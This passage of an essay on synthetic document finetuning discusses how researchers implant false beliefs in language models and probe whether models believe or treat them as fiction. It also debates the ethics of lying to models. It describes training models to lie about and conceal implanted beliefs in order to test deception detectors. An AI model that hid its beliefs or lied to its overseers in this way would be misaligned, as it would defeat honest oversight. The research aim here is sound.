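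Slocum and colleagues suggest that when the model is instructed to pretend, training changes a part of it that handles role-play and leaves its ordinary truthful character unchanged. The prompt also already contains the false account, which leaves the model little to learn, but this simpler explanation can't be complete because the longer label also summarised the account and didn't have this effect. An island designer should therefore worry more about training conversations that invite the model to play along than about documents that look artificial.

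The models' descriptions of their own training also count against the fiction reading. If a model had stored a claim as fiction, it should mention the claim more often when asked what false information it recently learned than when asked what true information. Slocum and colleagues asked both questions, and the models mentioned the implanted subject at similar rates. The researchers infer that the subject came up because training had made it prominent, not because the model had marked it as false.

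Smith and colleagues ran another simple test on Gemini, Google's family of models, using scenarios from an honesty benchmark. In one, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its posture and expression. When the researchers told the model to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. But when its prompt stated that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get it to drop that identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Researchers could also tell an SDF model to stop role-playing before asking about the implanted fact.

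The idea that the model treats the world as fiction fits egregiously false claims better. Those claims often fail under scrutiny, and a probe that detects implanted falsehoods relies partly on features for hypothetical scenarios. A single model might therefore believe a false report about a vote in Kansas while treating an inverse cube law of gravity as hypothetical.

### Familiar fiction and unseen inventions

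Language models also respond differently to fiction they probably know from pretraining than to inventions they have never seen. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared responses to the two in 21 open models, using statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions. One familiar fictional statement was that Bikini Bottom, from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, is in the Pacific Ocean. An unseen one was that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates, both names the researchers generated.

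They measured how many real truths a model stopped accepting when such statements counted as true. In the behavioural version, they put 100 fictional or generated statements before a real one, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and asked whether the real one was true, false or neither. In the version with probes, they retrained a probe with the fictional or generated statements labelled as true. In both versions, the retraction rate is

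ρ = (truths accepted before but not after) / (truths accepted before).

The generated statements usually caused more retractions than the fictional ones, and the behavioural rate was often above 0.5. The researchers matched some generated statements to the fictional ones on how often particular units of text follow one another, and they argue that such surface features can't fully explain the difference.

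This doesn't show that models believe familiar fiction. A model may already have a stable representation of Bikini Bottom, so that calling the claim true barely changes how it represents India. But in the behavioural version, 100 sentences about unknown places might also just make the model less willing to call anything true.

Before training, an invented island is as unfamiliar to the model as Norminsk. After training on thousands of documents about it, the island may be as familiar as Bikini Bottom, whether or not the model takes it to be real. The finding therefore suggests that if a probe scores claims about the island differently after training, the cause could be familiarity rather than belief.

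A designer could control for this by training a second copy of the model on texts that present the same island as the setting of a famous novel, including reviews, fan encyclopedias and interviews with the novelist. Both copies would learn the facts about the island equally well. A probe that gave the same scores in both would not be distinguishing reality from fiction. The kind of probe that Dies and colleagues used would suit this comparison because it has separate directions for true, false and neither, so it doesn't have to classify a fictional claim as true or false.

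### Knowing what the documents taught

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned to SDF to help them evaluate a deception detector. They needed examples of a model asserting something it believes to be false, so they had to know what the model believes. They had hoped to implant a belief with SDF, assume the model held it, and then train the model to lie about it.

They now think this doesn't get around the problem, because finding out whether SDF worked requires the same checks as finding out what an ordinary model believes. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF sometimes fails. An implanted belief, like any other, can also change with context or turn out to be role-play. Smith and colleagues expect the stability of a belief to depend mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it.

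Training the model to hide the belief makes it even harder to tell whether the model holds it, because the model no longer gives the answers that would have confirmed it. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend using beliefs that affect more than what a model asserts. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is of a particular gender and not to reveal this directly, and the belief still affects how the models behave. On the island, a belief could similarly affect the model's predictions about which households will fall ill.

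The best reply is that the designer at least knows what the documents taught. Nobody knows this for pretraining, because the text is too vast to read and the process is hard to repeat with one fact reversed. With SDF, a researcher can keep an untouched copy of the model, train another copy on the opposite claim, and attribute any systematic difference between the copies to the documents.

This reply is partly successful, because it secures the labels for in-world truth that a probe experiment needs. But it doesn't show whether the model believes the documents, treats them as fiction or only reports what they say. Documents about cakes could produce any of these states, and in each case they would be the source of the difference from the untouched copy. On the island the designer knows even less, because the documents teach only the evidence about the well and leave the model to draw the conclusion.

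There may also be no precise fact about what the model believes. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. In their example, someone has left a keycard at home, and it may be equally accurate to say that the person believes it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. On this view, believing the world differs from treating it as fiction only if the model would behave differently in some situation, such as when someone asks about shipping routes.

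### Whether a simulator has beliefs

A more radical objection is that none of these distinctions applies, because a pretrained model only simulates human writers. Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which combine word sequences according to probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan similarly argued that a bare language model only predicts sequences and has no notion of truth. He allowed that it contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knows" Burundi is south of Rwanda is only a figure of speech. If he is right, training on the island's documents gives the model more writers to imitate, and it can still only report what writers say.

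Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. In the same way, a model trained only to predict words may track what is true because this improves its predictions. They don't claim that every model must do so, since in some environments accurate beliefs bring little advantage, and forming beliefs at all may even be a disadvantage. Whether a given language model has beliefs is therefore largely an empirical question.

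The reply refutes the claim that belief is impossible, but usefulness for prediction can't settle whether a model believes the island is real. Knowing that the well causes the fever helps the model predict the ledgers just as much if it represents the island as part of a novel. Only links to other text could favour one representation over the other, for example if the documents placed the island near a real port.

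A milder version of the simulator view leaves open whether the model believes the world. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the "Persona Selection Model" of Marks and colleagues (2026), which holds that pretraining inclines a model to adopt the persona that best fits its context. They also cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it. Their results suggest that a model can take on a role even when its truth signal does not match the role's beliefs, since most of their models took on a historical identity while the era's false beliefs still scored well below true ones.

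### Brittleness, trust and disclosure

In the online discussion of Wang and colleagues' April 2025 post, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that SDF creates an adversarial relationship with models, makes them more paranoid and distressed, and produces brittle beliefs. On the last point, he compared the models to Soviet party members who learned the propaganda in *Pravda* and repeated it on suitable occasions, perhaps without believing it. This is the reporting reading. He added that a model's underlying predictive machinery probably already detects that the documents sound synthetic.

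Sam Marks, who helped develop SDF, found the comparison unconvincing. The training uses documents that resemble web pages, and the chatbot then adopts their claims in conversation without having been taught to recite them. When his team told models about the technique and asked for the truth, they still gave the implanted answers. Kulveit agreed that the question was empirical, but pointed out that developers had already trained some models on doubtful statements such as "I don't have any goals", and users could sometimes lead those models to question them. He expected implanted beliefs to become less stable as models get better at examining their own thinking.

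Later experiments by Slocum and colleagues partly support both Kulveit and Marks. As Kulveit suspected, the original Llama model rated the synthetic documents on most subjects as highly artificial, but it still adopted the claims when trained on them. As Marks had reported, models struggled to identify their implanted facts in reply to a single question, but they did better after four turns with help from a second model. The GPT-4.1 series, the most capable models in these experiments, adopted the false facts very strongly after training on conversations. Those models are now old, so Kulveit's prediction about more reflective models remains open.

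The two also disagreed about honesty. Marks thought the concerns about adversarial dynamics and distress applied mainly to widely deployed models, and that developers could mostly address them by disclosing that they had used the technique. He compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course will include some false information, in order to frustrate anyone planning to make a weapon. He thought most people would still trust the professor on other subjects.

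Kulveit doubted that researchers could keep experiments separate from deployment. Experiments often need to resemble deployment, so a deployed model may suspect that it is in an experiment and distrust what its developers tell it. He also regarded fine-tuning as a privileged channel, because developers choose its data to guide the model, whereas pretraining text unavoidably contains lies and spam. Disclosing that developers sometimes lie in fine-tuning could teach the model to distrust everything. He would have minded less if the researchers had presented the work as a test of robustness to false information.

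Marks partly agreed. He wanted developers to be able to make agreements with models that trusted them, and he admitted that lying to models in the laboratory could make deployed models less trusting. He thought trust with research models was already lost, because researchers routinely tell them false things in tests. He also asked whether a narrower disclosure, limited to false virology textbooks, would really harm trust on other subjects.

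Disclosing SDF in general terms may do little to undermine researchers' use of it. Slocum and colleagues put Anthropic's post about SDF in the prompts of trained models, without identifying the specific false facts, and the models' belief in those facts did not fall. This also weakens the case for disclosure as a protection, because a description of the technique did not enable the models to correct what they had learned.
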